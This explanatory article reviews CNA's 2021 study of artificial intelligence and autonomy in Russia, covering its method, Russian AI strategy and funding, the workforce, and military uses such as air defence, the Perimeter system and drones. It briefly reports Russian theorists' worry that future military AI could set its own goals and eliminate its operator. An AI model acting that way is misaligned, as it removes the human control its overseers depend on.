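# CNA's 2021 study "Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia"

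## How the study was made, 2020 to May 2021

*Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2021) examines how the Russian government, armed forces, companies and universities develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). Eight researchers at CNA, an American research organisation, wrote it. Jeffrey Edmonds and Samuel Bendett are listed first, and the other six are Mary Chesnut, Anya Fink, Michael Kofman, Dmitry Gorenburg, Julian Waller and Kasey Stricklin. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the Pentagon office then responsible for spreading AI through the US military, sponsored the study. CNA's catalogue lists it at 256 pages, with the date 12 May 2021. It became public on Monday 24 May, according to the Newsweek reporter O'Connor (2021) in *Russia Is Building an Army of Robot Weapons*.

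CNA, formerly the Center for Naval Analyses, is a non-profit in Arlington, Virginia. It is a federally funded research and development centre, meaning a private body that does research for a government department under a standing arrangement. Its main client is the US Navy, but it also serves other defence agencies. CNA's Russia Studies Program produced the study. Three weeks before the study's date, Bendett (2021), in *Russian Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research, Development, Test & Evaluation (RDT&E)*, told a webinar audience that the program covers Russian weapons development, the defence industry, influence operations and decisions about escalation. The program focuses more on Russia than on computing, and the study reflects this.

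On its project page, CNA calls *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* "the first major piece of US research" to set out Russia's main initiatives in AI and autonomy. CNA is describing its own study, and American analysts, including Bendett, had already written about Russian drones and ground robots. The study cites some of that earlier work. CNA's claim is easier to accept if "major" refers to breadth, since the study covers weapons, laws, budgets, schools and foreign partners in one volume.

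### Why the Pentagon wanted it

Western discussion of Russian AI in these years relied heavily on one remark by Vladimir Putin. On 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, he said that whoever became the leader in AI would become the ruler of the world. He was holding an "open lesson" in the Yaroslavl region, which the organisers expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch online. By 2020 the remark was a stock way to introduce the subject. For example, the host of the American podcast Mind Matters News (2020) quoted a version of it before interviewing Bendett.

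The context of Putin's statement that the leader in artificial intelligence will rule the world is more guarded than the statement itself. He also spoke of "colossal opportunities, but also threats that are difficult to predict", as the Fortune reporter Meyer noted in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (2017), and the Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (2017) presents the statement as a warning. In his opening remarks, which Kremlin.ru's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) reproduces, Putin had told the same pupils that some countries had far larger populations than Russia and others much more effective technology. The statement is poor evidence of what Russia was building, because it was a forecast about the world from a leader who had just conceded that Russia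 was behind in some areas.

The Pentagon set up the JAIC in June 2018 to get AI tools to the armed services quickly and to coordinate the department's AI projects costing more than $15 million a year. In March 2019 its director told a Senate subcommittee that China and Russia were making "significant investments in AI for military purposes", and that these threatened to erode American advantages. His testimony, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (Shanahan 2019), gave no figure for Russian spending and named no Russian system, so the office had an obvious use for a detailed study of AI in Russia.

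Shanahan's successor, Lieutenant General Michael Groen, explained after the study came out why it had been commissioned. He told Tadjdeh (2021), in the National Defense magazine article *Algorithmic Warfare*, that the Russian military "seeks to be a leader in weaponizing AI technology". In the full text, reposted by the American Security Council Foundation, Groen granted that Russia did not lead in commercial or academic AI research, but he compared AI with the internet. Russia had played no major part in developing computer networks, he said, yet had become a leader in using them for cyberattacks.

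The same analogy appears in the study, where a footnote credits it to Gregory Allen, the JAIC's chief of strategy and communications. The sponsor's staff had therefore supplied part of the study's reasoning, and the sponsor's director then repeated it to the press while discussing the study, so his remarks are not independent support for the analogy. This does not show that the JAIC steered the findings. The title page has the usual notice that the opinions are CNA's, and Edmonds and colleagues warned against fears of a decisive Russian breakthrough as firmly as they warned against writing Russia off.

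### From newsletter to report

The team began by publishing a newsletter, *Artificial Intelligence in Russia*, every two weeks. The fifth issue is dated 1 July 2020, so the first must have appeared in about May. The newsletter was part of the same commission as the study, and the official form for the fifth issue (Fink 2020) lists the JAIC and the Navy Department as sponsors. More than twenty issues came out before the final report.

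Each issue summarised recent Russian-language reports under fixed headings. In July 2020 CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020) had sections on government and law, the military, companies, and education, followed by a "spotlight" on one organisation, in that issue the Advanced Research Foundation (ARF), Russia's counterpart to the American defence research agency DARPA. By March 2021 it also had a section on international collaboration. The twenty-second issue of CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2021) has 34 numbered items, only six of them military, and a spotlight on Kronshtadt, a drone maker. The team cited the Russian report or reports behind each item.

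The team says it used the newsletters to work out how the ministries, institutes and firms that recurred from issue to issue were related. It then mapped what it calls the AI ecosystem, the linked state bodies, companies, military organisations and universities that fund, develop and use AI. It says the map also helped it find subjects that needed deeper research. The newsletter's headings correspond closely to the report's later chapters, and the team drew its longer descriptions of individual weapons from systems that had featured in the newsletters. Some of this material was dated by the time the report appeared. The citations for the Bylina, an electronic warfare system, show that the researchers consulted their sources in June 2020, eleven months before publication.

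Building a survey from a fortnightly digest introduces a bias, because the digest picks up announcements, and companies announce the start of a project far more readily than its end. The team was alert to this in at least one case. Its catalogue of weapons still lists a family of combat drones that the aircraft maker MiG said in 2019 it was developing, but notes that MiG had so far shown none of them to the public.

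### What the sources can bear

The study is based on publicly available material. Edmonds and colleagues list laws, official statements, companies' product information, Russian military journals, conference proceedings and individual publications. They say the mix varied by chapter, and that they relied heavily on official documents for the section on government and more on Russian news reports for the military section.

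Two items in CNA's March 2021 issue differ in how easily an outsider could check them. The first covers a Transport Ministry plan to identify passengers by biometrics at 6 percent of Russia's 202 airports, or at least 12, by the start of 2024. Anyone could check that in 2024 by counting the airports. The federal budget included 585.2 million rubles for the underlying information system, but the 12 airports would need another 3.8 billion, and the ministry had not said where that money would come from. The second item covers the Okhotnik, a heavy combat drone that was supposed to have onboard AI and might carry hypersonic missiles. Its sources are articles in the newspaper Izvestia and a report by the state news agency RIA Novosti, which relay the views of military commentators and a test pilot but give no specification or test result that an outsider could check.

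Official documents also have a weakness, because they record intentions rather than results. In the same issue, a deputy economy minister explains why work under an AI strategy signed in 2019 had slipped to 2021. Readers can at least see that a target was missed. They can't assess a claim such as the one by Rostec, the state arms conglomerate, that a new control system for robots made combat systems three times as effective, without knowing what the systems were more effective at or which system they were compared with. The study reports the figure as Rostec's claim, citing the website of Zvezda, the Russian defence ministry's television channel.

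The military chapter has the weakest sources, which matters for the whole study because it is also the longest chapter. It runs to 76 pages, compared with 19 for government and law. Together with the two appendices on defence organisations and weapons, it takes up more than two fifths of the volume.

Edmonds and colleagues caution that many of the people who speak and write about AI in Russia do not necessarily understand the field. A general or a sales manager may call a system intelligent because it has an autopilot, and a journalist will repeat the word. The team asked CNA's own Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence to help judge the technical significance of such reports. Bendett was himself a member of the center, according to Mind Matters News. The researchers add that technical review was not their emphasis, so the study is much better evidence of who was working on what,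 and of what they said about it, than of whether any given system worked.

The study reproduces part of a podcast interview that bears on whether open sources can reveal a secret programme. Sergey Levine, a Russian-born AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said he would be very surprised by a major breakthrough from a laboratory outside the open scientific community, because almost every result is a small modification of earlier published work. He added that the best Russian papers were already appearing in English. His argument is fair for basic research, and it suggests that a careful reader of public material would not miss a Russian lead of several years. It is much weaker for weapons, where the question is how an army applies widely known methods. The Russian government had not disclosed, for instance, how much AI or autonomy there was in the Poseidon, a nuclear-armed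 underwater drone. In such cases, the team used published speculation where it seemed reasonable.

### What counts as autonomous

The study quotes the Pentagon's definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to contrast them with the Russian military's looser terms, but its tables group systems by type rather than by these definitions. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can choose targets and attack them "without further intervention by a human operator". This includes systems that a human supervises and can override, provided that they do not need the human in order to act. A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, is meant to engage only targets or groups of targets that a human operator has selected.

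Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on who picks the target. A missile that steers itself for a hundred kilometres towards a ship that an officer chose is semi-autonomous, while a much simpler device that waits, detects a vehicle and fires on its own is autonomous.

The Russian defence ministry's online encyclopedia defines a broader term, "robotic system", as a system that perceives its environment and, on that basis, performs certain actions "both autonomously and with an operator in the control loop". The entry's typical military example is an uncrewed vehicle with elements of AI, navigation devices and manipulators that can take over human tasks. It may be a combat machine, such as a tank destroyer, or a support machine for reconnaissance, mine clearing or decontamination. Bendett used the same definition in his April 2021 slides.

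Edmonds and colleagues point out that this definition does not distinguish autonomy from AI and robotics, or armed systems from unarmed ones. They also found no clear official set of categories in Russian military writing, and no rigorous discussion of where semi-autonomous ends and autonomous begins. On that point they cite *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots*, a 2021 report by Allik, Fahey and colleagues from an Estonian think tank. They acknowledge that the whole field has trouble defining autonomy.

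Autonomous systems are hard to count in practice. Citing an Izvestia article, the team reports that the Pantsir air defence system can operate semi-autonomously: it finds targets, ranks them by danger and recommends how to defeat them. But according to the article's headline, as translated in the study's footnote, the system can counter attacks without operator input. The first description leaves the decision to a human, which makes the Pantsir semi-autonomous in the American sense, while the second makes it an autonomous weapon. Without an agreed Russian vocabulary, an analyst cannot tell whether the two phrases describe two modes of operation, two versions of the system or a journalist's exaggeration. The Galtel, an underwater vehicle that surveyed the seabed off the Syrian port of Tartus, is hard to classify for a different reason. It navigates by itself and fits the Russian definition,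 but neither American category applies because it is not a weapon.

To partly get around this, the team borrowed a scheme from the defence analyst Andrew Williams, who describes autonomy along seven dimensions: having goals, sensing, interpreting, rationalizing, making decisions, evaluating and adapting. A system can have more of one and less of another. The scheme helps in thinking about autonomy, but it is hard to use for counting. The table that illustrates these dimensions in the Russian military strays from that subject, including dredging platforms designed for a port company and software for designing aircraft turbines. It also labels the Marker, a ground robot, as an underwater vehicle.

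Groen told Tadjdeh that the study had identified more than 150 "AI-enabled military systems" in various stages of development. The team used a looser standard than that phrase suggests, and counted any system that a report mentioned in connection with AI or autonomy.

The study opens with a chapter on Russian power in general, which the team wrote for readers who know AI better than they know Russia. The next chapters cover government and law, the AI ecosystem, education, the private sector, the military and international cooperation. Four appendices list laws, conferences, defence organisations and weapons.

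## Russia's AI strategy, money, companies and workforce as the study found them in 2021

Edmonds and colleagues judged that Russia was "not positioned to produce AI-related breakthroughs" but could follow closely behind the countries that did. They thought it could also become a global leader in turning AI into weapons, but saw little prospect of its commercial or academic AI sector matching those of the United States or China in the near to medium term.

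The claim about weapons rests largely on Gregory Allen's analogy with Russia's success in cyber operations. The analogy holds for ideas and software, because researchers publish most AI methods and a competent Russian team could apply them without inventing them.

The comparison with cyber operations is much weaker for equipment. Hackers need skill, ordinary computers and a connection to an existing network, and they can copy a finished program at almost no cost. Training a large AI model takes great numbers of specialised chips, and a drone that recognises targets needs a processor in every airframe. The drones must also be manufactured in quantity, and skill in cyber operations doesn't help with that. Edmonds and colleagues themselves describe Russian industry as good at prototypes but poor at serial production, typically because one supplier fails to deliver an essential component and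 holds up the rest.

### The plans, 2018 to 2020

In March 2018 the defence ministry, the science ministry and the Russian Academy of Sciences held a conference that produced ten recommendations on AI, none of which mentioned private companies. Two months later Putin issued a decree on national development goals, and in December 2018 the government approved the Digital Economy programme to carry out the digital part. The programme was meant to raise digital development spending from all sources to 5.1 percent of GDP in 2024, up from 1.9 percent in 2018. AI became a separate heading in the programme only in 2020.

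The state-controlled bank Sber, then called Sberbank, drafted the two AI documents that followed in October 2019, a roadmap and a national strategy. The roadmap divided AI into technologies such as computer vision and speech recognition and estimated the cost of each, with the most going to decision-making systems. The national strategy, which Putin approved by decree on 10 October, runs to 2030 and has no budget. Its official summary, *National strategy*, lists six tasks, covering research, software, data, hardware, skilled staff and regulation. The strategy also gave Russian law its first definition of AI, as a set of technological solutions that imitate human cognitive functions and achieve results at least comparable to human intellectual work on specific tasks.

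The AI federal project, also drafted by Sber, added money and yearly targets. Its charter, the Government Commission on Digital Development's *Паспорт федерального проекта "Искусственный интеллект"* (2020), covers 2021 to 2024. By the end of that period, the state was to have supported 1,199 AI developers, and every school pupil was to be taking a module on AI. The hardware targets were far more modest: a market survey, a shared test centre for at least ten companies a year, and three specialised computing systems by 2024.

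The government also created regulatory sandboxes, which let approved firms test technologies that existing law would prohibit. A five-year experiment began in Moscow on 1 July 2020, and a three-year national version, which also covered other digital technologies, took effect in January 2021. The first projects included robotic hotels, cargo drones and commercial self-driving cars. The Moscow law excluded firms under dominant foreign ownership. It also let developers process anonymised health data without the patient's consent, which privacy experts criticised.

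### Following the money

The sums attached to these plans changed several times in fourteen months.

| Date | Plan | Total, billion rubles | State budget's share, billion rubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Sber's roadmap | 392 | 57 |
| Early 2020 | Draft federal project | 125 | 89.7 |
| Mid-August 2020 | Revised draft | 27.7 | 22.4 |
| Late August 2020 | Approved project | about 36 | 22.5, plus 6.9 from an electronics programme |
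| December 2020 | Figure given to Putin | 86.5 | 24.6 |

The two drafts come from Kommersant's *Искусственно раздутый интеллект* ("Artificially inflated intelligence", 2020). The breakdown of the approved sum comes from ICT.Moscow's *"Artificial Intelligence" federal project was approved* (2020), which also reports that the health and agriculture ministries had refused to endorse the project.

The fall from 125 billion to 27.7 billion rubles may overstate the cut. A source familiar with the budgeting told Kommersant that the smaller figure was only the "central part", and that ministries would pay for other work from their own digitisation budgets. The total could then exceed the original plan. Nobody outside the government could check this, because the money would be spread across ministries.

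The project's planned funding recovered in December, when Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko told Putin that it would receive 86.5 billion rubles, including 55 billion from Sber. But Sber's contribution was larger than the whole increase since August. The two named sources account for all but 6.9 billion of the total, and this remainder matches either of the smaller items in the August version. The December total was still only 22 percent of what Sber had said was necessary a year earlier.

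Edmonds and colleagues cite reports that the draft budget for 2021 to 2023 then cut the project's state funding from 22.5 billion to 16.5 billion rubles. The second figure also appears in the Russian Ministry of Economic Development's *Draft Resolutions have been Prepared Concerning the Allocation of 16.5 Billion Rubles*. But the 22.5 billion was for four years and the 16.5 billion for three, which is 5.6 billion and 5.5 billion a year, so there may have been hardly any cut.

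The government also struggled to spend the money it allocated. In 2019 the Digital Economy programme spent 53.6 percent of its budget, the worst result of any national project, and in the first nine months of 2020 it spent 20.6 percent of the year's allocation. Russian commentators blamed poor management and the lack of an overall concept, and the pandemic made matters worse in 2020. That July, Putin moved the deadline for the national goals from 2024 to 2030. These spending rates predate the AI project, which began in 2021, but they suggest that the ministries that would run it might underspend again. If the project had spent its 24.6 billion rubles of federal money at the 2019 rate, it would have spent about 13 billion over four years, or roughly $44 million a year at 75 rubles to the dollar, the approximate rate CNA used in its August 2020 newsletter.

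### What a ruble buys

Edmonds and colleagues warn against converting Russian budgets into dollars at market exchange rates. At those rates, the United States spent about $700 billion on defence and Russia about $60 billion, a ratio of almost 12 to 1. But Russia pays its soldiers and arms factories in rubles, at much lower prices. Adjusting for this difference using purchasing power parity (PPP) puts Russian military spending at $150 billion to $180 billion. The ratio then falls to between 3.9 and 4.7 to 1, which the team rounds to 4 to 1. The same adjustment moves Russia from the world's eleventh largest economy to its sixth.

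The team suggests applying the correction to AI budgets too, particularly where the inputs are local. The effect depends on the share of imports, because an imported chip costs its world price whatever a Russian engineer earns. The team values 1.6 trillion rubles of arms procurement at about $55 billion, which implies 29 rubles to the dollar. At that rate, the AI project's 24.6 billion rubles of federal money would be worth about $850 million, instead of $330 million at the market rate. If half the money were spent on imports, the total would be worth about $590 million, and if four fifths were, about $430 million. The arms rate is only a stand-in, since nobody had calculated a rate for AI.

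Russian AI depended on imports. Edmonds and colleagues cite an analysis from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, that describes reliance on American, Taiwanese and South Korean semiconductors and a small Russian electronics industry focused on military products. Sber developed its Christofari supercomputer with the American chip company Nvidia. Computing power is still a problem. According to www1.ru (2026), Sber and Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, asked the state for either 400 billion rubles a year or 450 billion for a shared data centre, but the government was not ready to pay.

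The PPP correction also has a weakness on the labour side. According to the same think tank, Russian developers earned about a quarter of what their American counterparts did. Low pay makes each ruble go further in a PPP calculation, but Edmonds and colleagues think it was probably also the main reason developers emigrated.

### Why state companies led

State companies led partly because they had the money. The state controlled more than 70 percent of the financial system, and private investment in Russian AI was only $172.5 million in 2019. Political trust mattered too. Sber's chief executive, German Gref, was a longtime ally of Putin, and the bank had invested early in AI for its own operations. Yandex had comparable skills, but the government distrusted it because it was private. In 2019 Yandex accepted a restructuring that gave a Kremlin-linked group a veto over major decisions. The state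 arms conglomerate Rostec had no official role in the AI plans, although it drafted the roadmaps for blockchain and the internet of things.

Sber therefore wrote the plans, promised most of the money and stood to profit from the results, so it had an interest in its own estimate that Russia needed 392 billion rubles. But the bank's commitment was real and has grown. Gref said in November 2025 that Sber had invested 150 billion rubles in AI that year and would invest 350 billion in 2026, according to Interfax's *Sberbank to increase investments in AI to 350 bln rubles in 2026* (2025).

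Edmonds and colleagues see rent-seeking as the main risk of this arrangement, with firms making money by securing state favours instead of offering something better. An analyst at the Gaidar Institute, a Russian economic research body, argued that direct subsidies would remove firms' incentive to become more efficient. Nikolai Legkodimov of the consultancy KPMG told Kommersant that subsidies would make companies better at obtaining state money than at AI. CNA (July 2020) reported similar cynicism among private firms. It also reported that people in the industry feared officials would divert AI funds to other technologies if they merged the AI project with a broader one.

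The evidence for this risk is suggestive. Surveys found that 72 percent of large companies used state support, against 42 percent of small ones, and that 39 percent of startups were disappointed with it. These figures don't show whether the support made anyone less inventive. There is also evidence against the risk. Moscow's network of more than 100,000 surveillance cameras gave the startup NtechLab a large customer for its facial recognition software, and the city used the system to enforce quarantine. A state that buys a product can see whether it works, which is harder with a research grant. The team also found AI firms less exposed to corruption than most Russian businesses, because they were small and needed few premises or licences.

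The Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT), a leading centre of Russian AI research, counted 198 AI startups in Russia. They made up about 2 percent of the world total, in line with Russia's share of the world economy, but attracted only 0.3 percent of the investment.

### Workers and research

A deputy head of the digital ministry put the shortage of IT staff at between 500,000 and 1 million. That estimate covers everyone from specialists to generalists, so it is a poor measure of the shortage in AI. Edmonds and colleagues cite Gref's 2019 estimate that Russia had 6,000 to 6,500 AI developers, which he said was fewer than worked at one Microsoft laboratory. MIPT counted 16,000 active AI researchers, but probably included people in related fields. The team recognises that these figures can't be added or compared directly, because there was no agreed definition of an AI expert.

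The federal project aimed to raise the number of AI specialists trained each year from 650 in 2019 to 4,241 in 2024. An official responsible for staffing the Digital Economy programme expected growth in AI to create demand for an extra 95,000 people a year. Even a tenth of that demand would have exceeded the target. Russia was also losing people it had already trained. In 2020 business representatives warned the prime minister that 10,000 to 15,000 IT experts might leave by the end of 2021 because of the pandemic's effects on the industry.

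Russia's AI research was middling but improving. MIPT ranked the country 20th in the world by number of AI papers. In another ranking, of AI publications alone, it rose from 21st to 16th between 2018 and 2019. Russia was weakest at conferences, where AI researchers present much of their best work. MIPT counted 4,340 journal articles in 2019 but only 16 conference papers. The Government Commission on Digital Development used a different count, 33 papers at top-rated conferences that year, and set a target of 90 for 2024. The science ministry later reported 111 in *В 2024 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили контрольные значения*. The project could evidently meet a publication target, but about two papers a week would not have been enough to make so large a country a leader.

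MIPT also reported that Russia's investment in AI was 350 times lower than China's. China's economy was only about ten times larger at market exchange rates, so size explains little of the gap. But Edmonds and colleagues took the figure from a newspaper report and do not say whether it covers state money, private money or both. MIPT also had a stake in AI funding, since its AI centre was part of a state programme. In its *Artificial Intelligence Almanac* (2021), the centre recommended increasing AI research funding three to five times. The ratio is best read as a sign that the gap was very large.

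### Foreign partners

Russia planned to follow the leading countries in AI, so it needed access to them. By 2021 China was its main AI partner, partly because American sanctions and export controls were pushing the two countries closer. In 2019 they had launched a $1 billion joint investment fund focused on AI.

Most of the commercial activity came from one company, Huawei. It opened research centres in Russia, set up ten joint laboratories with Russian institutions and announced an AI "ecosystem" of 20 universities and 100,000 developers by 2025. It invested only $5 million in Russian partnerships in 2020. It also planned to spend $800 million with Russian suppliers over the six years to 2025, but it had spent $392 million with them in the previous three years, so the yearly amount would have barely changed. In 2019 Huawei bought the facial recognition technology of the Russian startup Vocord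 and hired most of its staff, so Russian expertise passed to a foreign company without anyone having to emigrate.

South Korea's Samsung had run a research centre in Moscow since 1993 and added one for AI in 2018. Samsung and Skoltech, a graduate institute near Moscow, developed software that could turn a single photograph into a video of a person speaking. Samsung's courses in AI and related subjects reached more than 1,000 students a year at 34 universities.

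Skoltech was also Russia's main academic link with the West. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) helped found it in 2011 and received $300 million for the first phase. MIT designed courses, trained students and helped hire the first professors. The partnership formally ran to 2024, but by 2021 it had shrunk mostly to educational exchanges as relations worsened. Commercial ties were even more limited, and included a data laboratory that Sber ran with Visa and tests of Yandex's driverless cars in Michigan.

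Edmonds and colleagues doubt that sanctions alone explain why so few foreign firms came to Russia. Sanctions did not stop Huawei or Samsung, yet other Asian companies stayed away. The team argues that companies had little commercial reason to come, because Russia was a fairly small market and offered few advantages they could not find in East Asia or the West. American rules at the time still allowed the export of some computer chips to Russia, so its developers had not yet had to work without them.

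## Military AI and autonomous weapons in the study

The Russian military wanted AI above all to help commanders understand the battlefield faster than their opponents. Edmonds and colleagues trace this priority to the Soviet military, which had enormous firepower but poor reconnaissance. Russia still had the same problem in its 2008 war with Georgia. Edmonds told the Air Force Times that the Russian military had struggled to "see" the battlefield and had relied instead on the brute force of its tanks and artillery.

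Russian commanders also feared an American air and missile attack. They had studied the US campaigns in Yugoslavia, Iraq, Libya and Afghanistan, and saw waves of long-range precision missiles as the main way the United States crippled an opponent early in a war. Russia could not match that strike force, so it built extensive air defences. Its strategists hoped AI would help these defences track many missiles arriving at different speeds and heights, and some claimed that only AI could react to hypersonic weapons in time.

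Another argument for military robots was that they could reduce casualties. Viktor Bondarev, a former head of Russia's Aerospace Forces, argued that machines should replace people on the battlefield where possible, partly because Russia had serious demographic problems. He said that losing a robot in an ambush would not matter, because it would have saved lives.

Russian strategists also had a defensive interest in AI. They believe foreign governments use information to turn Russians against their leaders, and they worried that AI would make this easier. The team found much less about AI in Russia's own cyber operations, and suggested the subject may be too technical or too secret for general discussion.

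The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (2022) also presents AI, robotics and autonomy as priorities for the Russian military. But the institute warns against explaining these priorities only by rivalry with other powers, because Russians also linked technological modernisation to their country's place in the world.

### The debate over human control

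Putin told an AI conference in December 2020 that AI would never replace humans and that people must ultimately control AI systems, which he called "faithful assistants". Yuri Borisov, a deputy defence minister in 2018, had argued that new technologies would not work without people because people create them. This argument is weak because people also create landmines, which work without a human operator.

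Colonel-General Vladimir Zarudnitsky, who headed the General Staff's military academy, took a different view. In January 2021 he wrote in *Military Thought*, the General Staff's journal, that greater autonomy for military robots was inevitable and that Russia needed to plan for it. He expected soldiers to move from controlling robots directly to assigning them tasks.

Putin and Zarudnitsky may disagree less than they seem to. An officer who orders a robot to clear a street is in control in the sense that he chose the task, even if the robot then chooses whom to shoot. In 2020 Vitaly Davydov, deputy director of the defence research agency ARF, combined the two positions, saying that robots would gradually replace living fighters but that a person would set the task and retain control. The American definitions depend on who selects the target, and his statement does not specify who would. Edmonds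 and colleagues looked for an explanation of where human control would end and the machine's independent action would begin, but found none.

*Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* reports a sense that full autonomy was coming whether Russians wanted it or not, and attributes this partly to Russian perceptions of American and Chinese plans. Those perceptions were sometimes selective. Three Russian colonels, writing in *Military Thought*, cited a 2019 American article that called for the United States to build an automated system for nuclear retaliation. They did not mention that Jack Shanahan, then director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, had publicly rejected the idea in September 2019.

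Sceptics included V. M. Burenok and two co-authors, who argued in a 2018 article that AI lacked the training data to produce the creative, high-risk solutions that a good commander finds. They were also concerned about future systems that could set their own goals and eliminate the operator. According to the NATO Defense College, Burenok had long been at the forefront of Russian military debates and had headed a defence ministry institute that studies how to develop and buy weapons.

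The study's account of Russian military thinking depends heavily on a few such texts. It cites Burenok's article for four separate points, including the likely near-term uses of AI and the value of robot swarms in cities, and the colonels' article at least seven times. These articles are good evidence of what some well-placed theorists thought, but weaker evidence of what most officers believed or what the defence ministry had decided. The ministry did announce in April 2021 that it would create an AI department.

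### Command and air defence

Most of Russia's plans for AI in command built on its automated control systems (ACS). An ACS collects, processes, stores and distributes the information that commanders need to direct troops and weapons. It could pass a target's position from a drone or radar to a headquarters and then to an artillery unit. Russia had many such systems for different branches and levels of command, and wanted to link them into one network. Neither the systems nor the network requires AI, but the network would gather data from every branch that AI could analyse.

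Two exercises in 2019 showed how the military hoped to use the network. In the Caspian Sea, the fleet put air, land and sea forces into what the Russian military calls a single information space. Crews entered detected targets in real time, and the command chose a method of attack for each type of target. Press reports said the system had "AI elements" but did not explain what those elements did.

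In an exercise in Crimea, an automated control system connected S-400 and Pantsir air defence systems with radar units, aircraft and the Black Sea Fleet to repel a simulated surprise attack by 70 cruise missiles. Humans still operated the control system, but the defence ministry expected a later version to detect targets and allocate missile strikes by itself. Izvestia had already credited the Pantsir with part of this ability. Edmonds and colleagues do not say how many missiles the defenders stopped, so the exercise is evidence of the military's plans and of some ability to connect its systems, but not of how well the defences would have worked.

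Cheap drones had attacked Russian bases in Syria several times. To counter this threat, the military was developing software that analyzed the terrain around a base and predicted the route a drone would take.

According to Russian reports, the five trucks of the Bylina electronic warfare system connect to headquarters and neighbouring units automatically, sort radio and radar signals into friendly and hostile, and jam the hostile ones without an operator. The defence ministry began fielding the system in 2018 and aimed to equip all its electronic warfare brigades by 2025. The military may have been willing to consider leaving out the operator because a mistake by the system would only disrupt communications.

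The National Defense Management Center (NDMC) was at the top of the command structure. In December 2019 Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu said Russia had a system that could predict armed conflicts. He described entering data on a past war, such as the number of ships, aircraft and missiles an attacking force brought to Yugoslavia. If a similar force gathered elsewhere, the system would act as an "alarm clock" and recommend a response based on earlier mistakes.

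The study compared Shoigu's claim with KAIROS, a research programme at the American agency DARPA. KAIROS aimed to recognise complex events by matching them to "schemas", or typical sequences of smaller events. DARPA said that earlier systems had either failed to match schemas to real events or needed too much manual training to be practical. The study found nothing comparable to schemas in reports on the NDMC, and little about how its system coded past wars or learned from mistakes. Shoigu's example amounts to counting forces, but a government that is bluffing may assemble the same ships and aircraft as one that intends to attack, and a computer would have few large wars from which to learn the difference.

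### Nuclear forces

Russian analysts feared an American first strike most when it came to nuclear weapons. They imagined the United States destroying most of Russia's missiles on the ground and then shooting down the few that Russia launched in reply. If American leaders believed this would work, they might be tempted to strike first. Satellites that could find Russia's truck-mounted missiles, the hardest part of its arsenal to destroy, would increase the danger.

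Russia appeared ready to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after detecting an attack but before the attack can destroy them. This leaves leaders very little time to decide. Russian military writers wanted AI to assess incoming threats and help plan a response, while leaving the decision to people. In February 2021 the state news agency TASS reported that Russia would upgrade its early warning radars with AI, but that no part of the system would "think" on its own.

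The Soviet Union built a much older automated system, Perimeter, nicknamed the "Dead Hand", which analysts believe Russia still uses. Officers switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors detect a nuclear attack and Russia's political leaders can no longer act, it can order the remaining forces to retaliate. This eases the pressure on the leaders to launch early, because they know retaliation will follow even if they die.

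Edmonds and colleagues describe Perimeter as semi-automatic because a human command unit supposedly checks the sensor data against the authority it has received. They infer that Russia prefers to keep people involved in such decisions. The inference is reasonable but depends on an uncertain description of a secret system. Perimeter also dates from the Cold War, so it is better evidence of a willingness to automate than of any use of modern AI.

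In March 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons that he said could reach anywhere in the world. The team lists five, including the Avangard glide vehicle and the Poseidon, and gives "guidance" as the AI or autonomy aspect of each. The Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone that resembles a torpedo and is meant to destroy coastal targets in retaliation. One Russian report suggested that it had complex algorithms for following the contours of the sea floor. The team points out that route planning is not new in robotics, and that crossing an ocean should be fairly simple unless the vehicle stays very close to the bottom. The Poseidon may therefore navigate for thousands of kilometres without much AI. If officers choose its target before launch, it is also semi-autonomous under the American definition.

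### Drones, ground robots and swarms

By July 2018, Russian reconnaissance drones had flown more than 23,000 missions in Syria, totalling 140,000 hours. Russia had no true strike drone there, so it left attacks to artillery and crewed aircraft. This was a large gap for a country that hoped to lead in military AI, but it was closing by 2021. Rostec said that Russian forces had tested two loitering munitions, the Kub and the Lancet, in Syria, and the defence ministry reported that soldiers there had used a portable command system to direct strikes by Orion drones.

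The British think tank Chatham House (2021) reported that Russia had tested over 600 new weapons and other equipment in combat in Syria, with 200 of them described as "next-generation". Chatham House thought it unwise for Western governments to dismiss Russia's potential in new technologies, though Western observers generally remained sceptical of it.

The 2020 war in Nagorno-Karabakh worried Russia's defence ministry. Azerbaijan's drones, loitering munitions and ground troops defeated Armenian forces in a few weeks. Russian officials and analysts concluded that many small drones were very hard to defend against. The ministry called for its own strike drones and loitering munitions that could penetrate air defences and work in swarms.

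*A warning to DoD* (Eversden, 2021) summarised the study as showing that Russia's AI work was driven largely by a perceived American threat and by lessons from Syria and Ukraine. The study contains much less about Ukraine than this suggests. Edmonds and colleagues note that foreign observers had recorded Russian drones over eastern Ukraine, but that Russian reporting on them was limited. The Russian defence ministry was open about its campaign in Syria, so a study based on Russian-language sources was bound to contain more about Syria, whichever war the Russian military was learning more from.

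The most ambitious drone was the Okhotnik, a 20-tonne stealth aircraft. In September 2019 it flew alongside a crewed Su-57 fighter, a first step towards a "loyal wingman", a drone that accompanies a fighter and takes orders from the fighter's pilot. An official said in April 2021 that deliveries should begin in 2024. The military also expected the Altius, a long-range drone, to plan its own route around air defences, find targets and calculate when to drop its bombs. These capabilities were still only planned, and at the time human operators controlled Russian military drones at every stage of flight.

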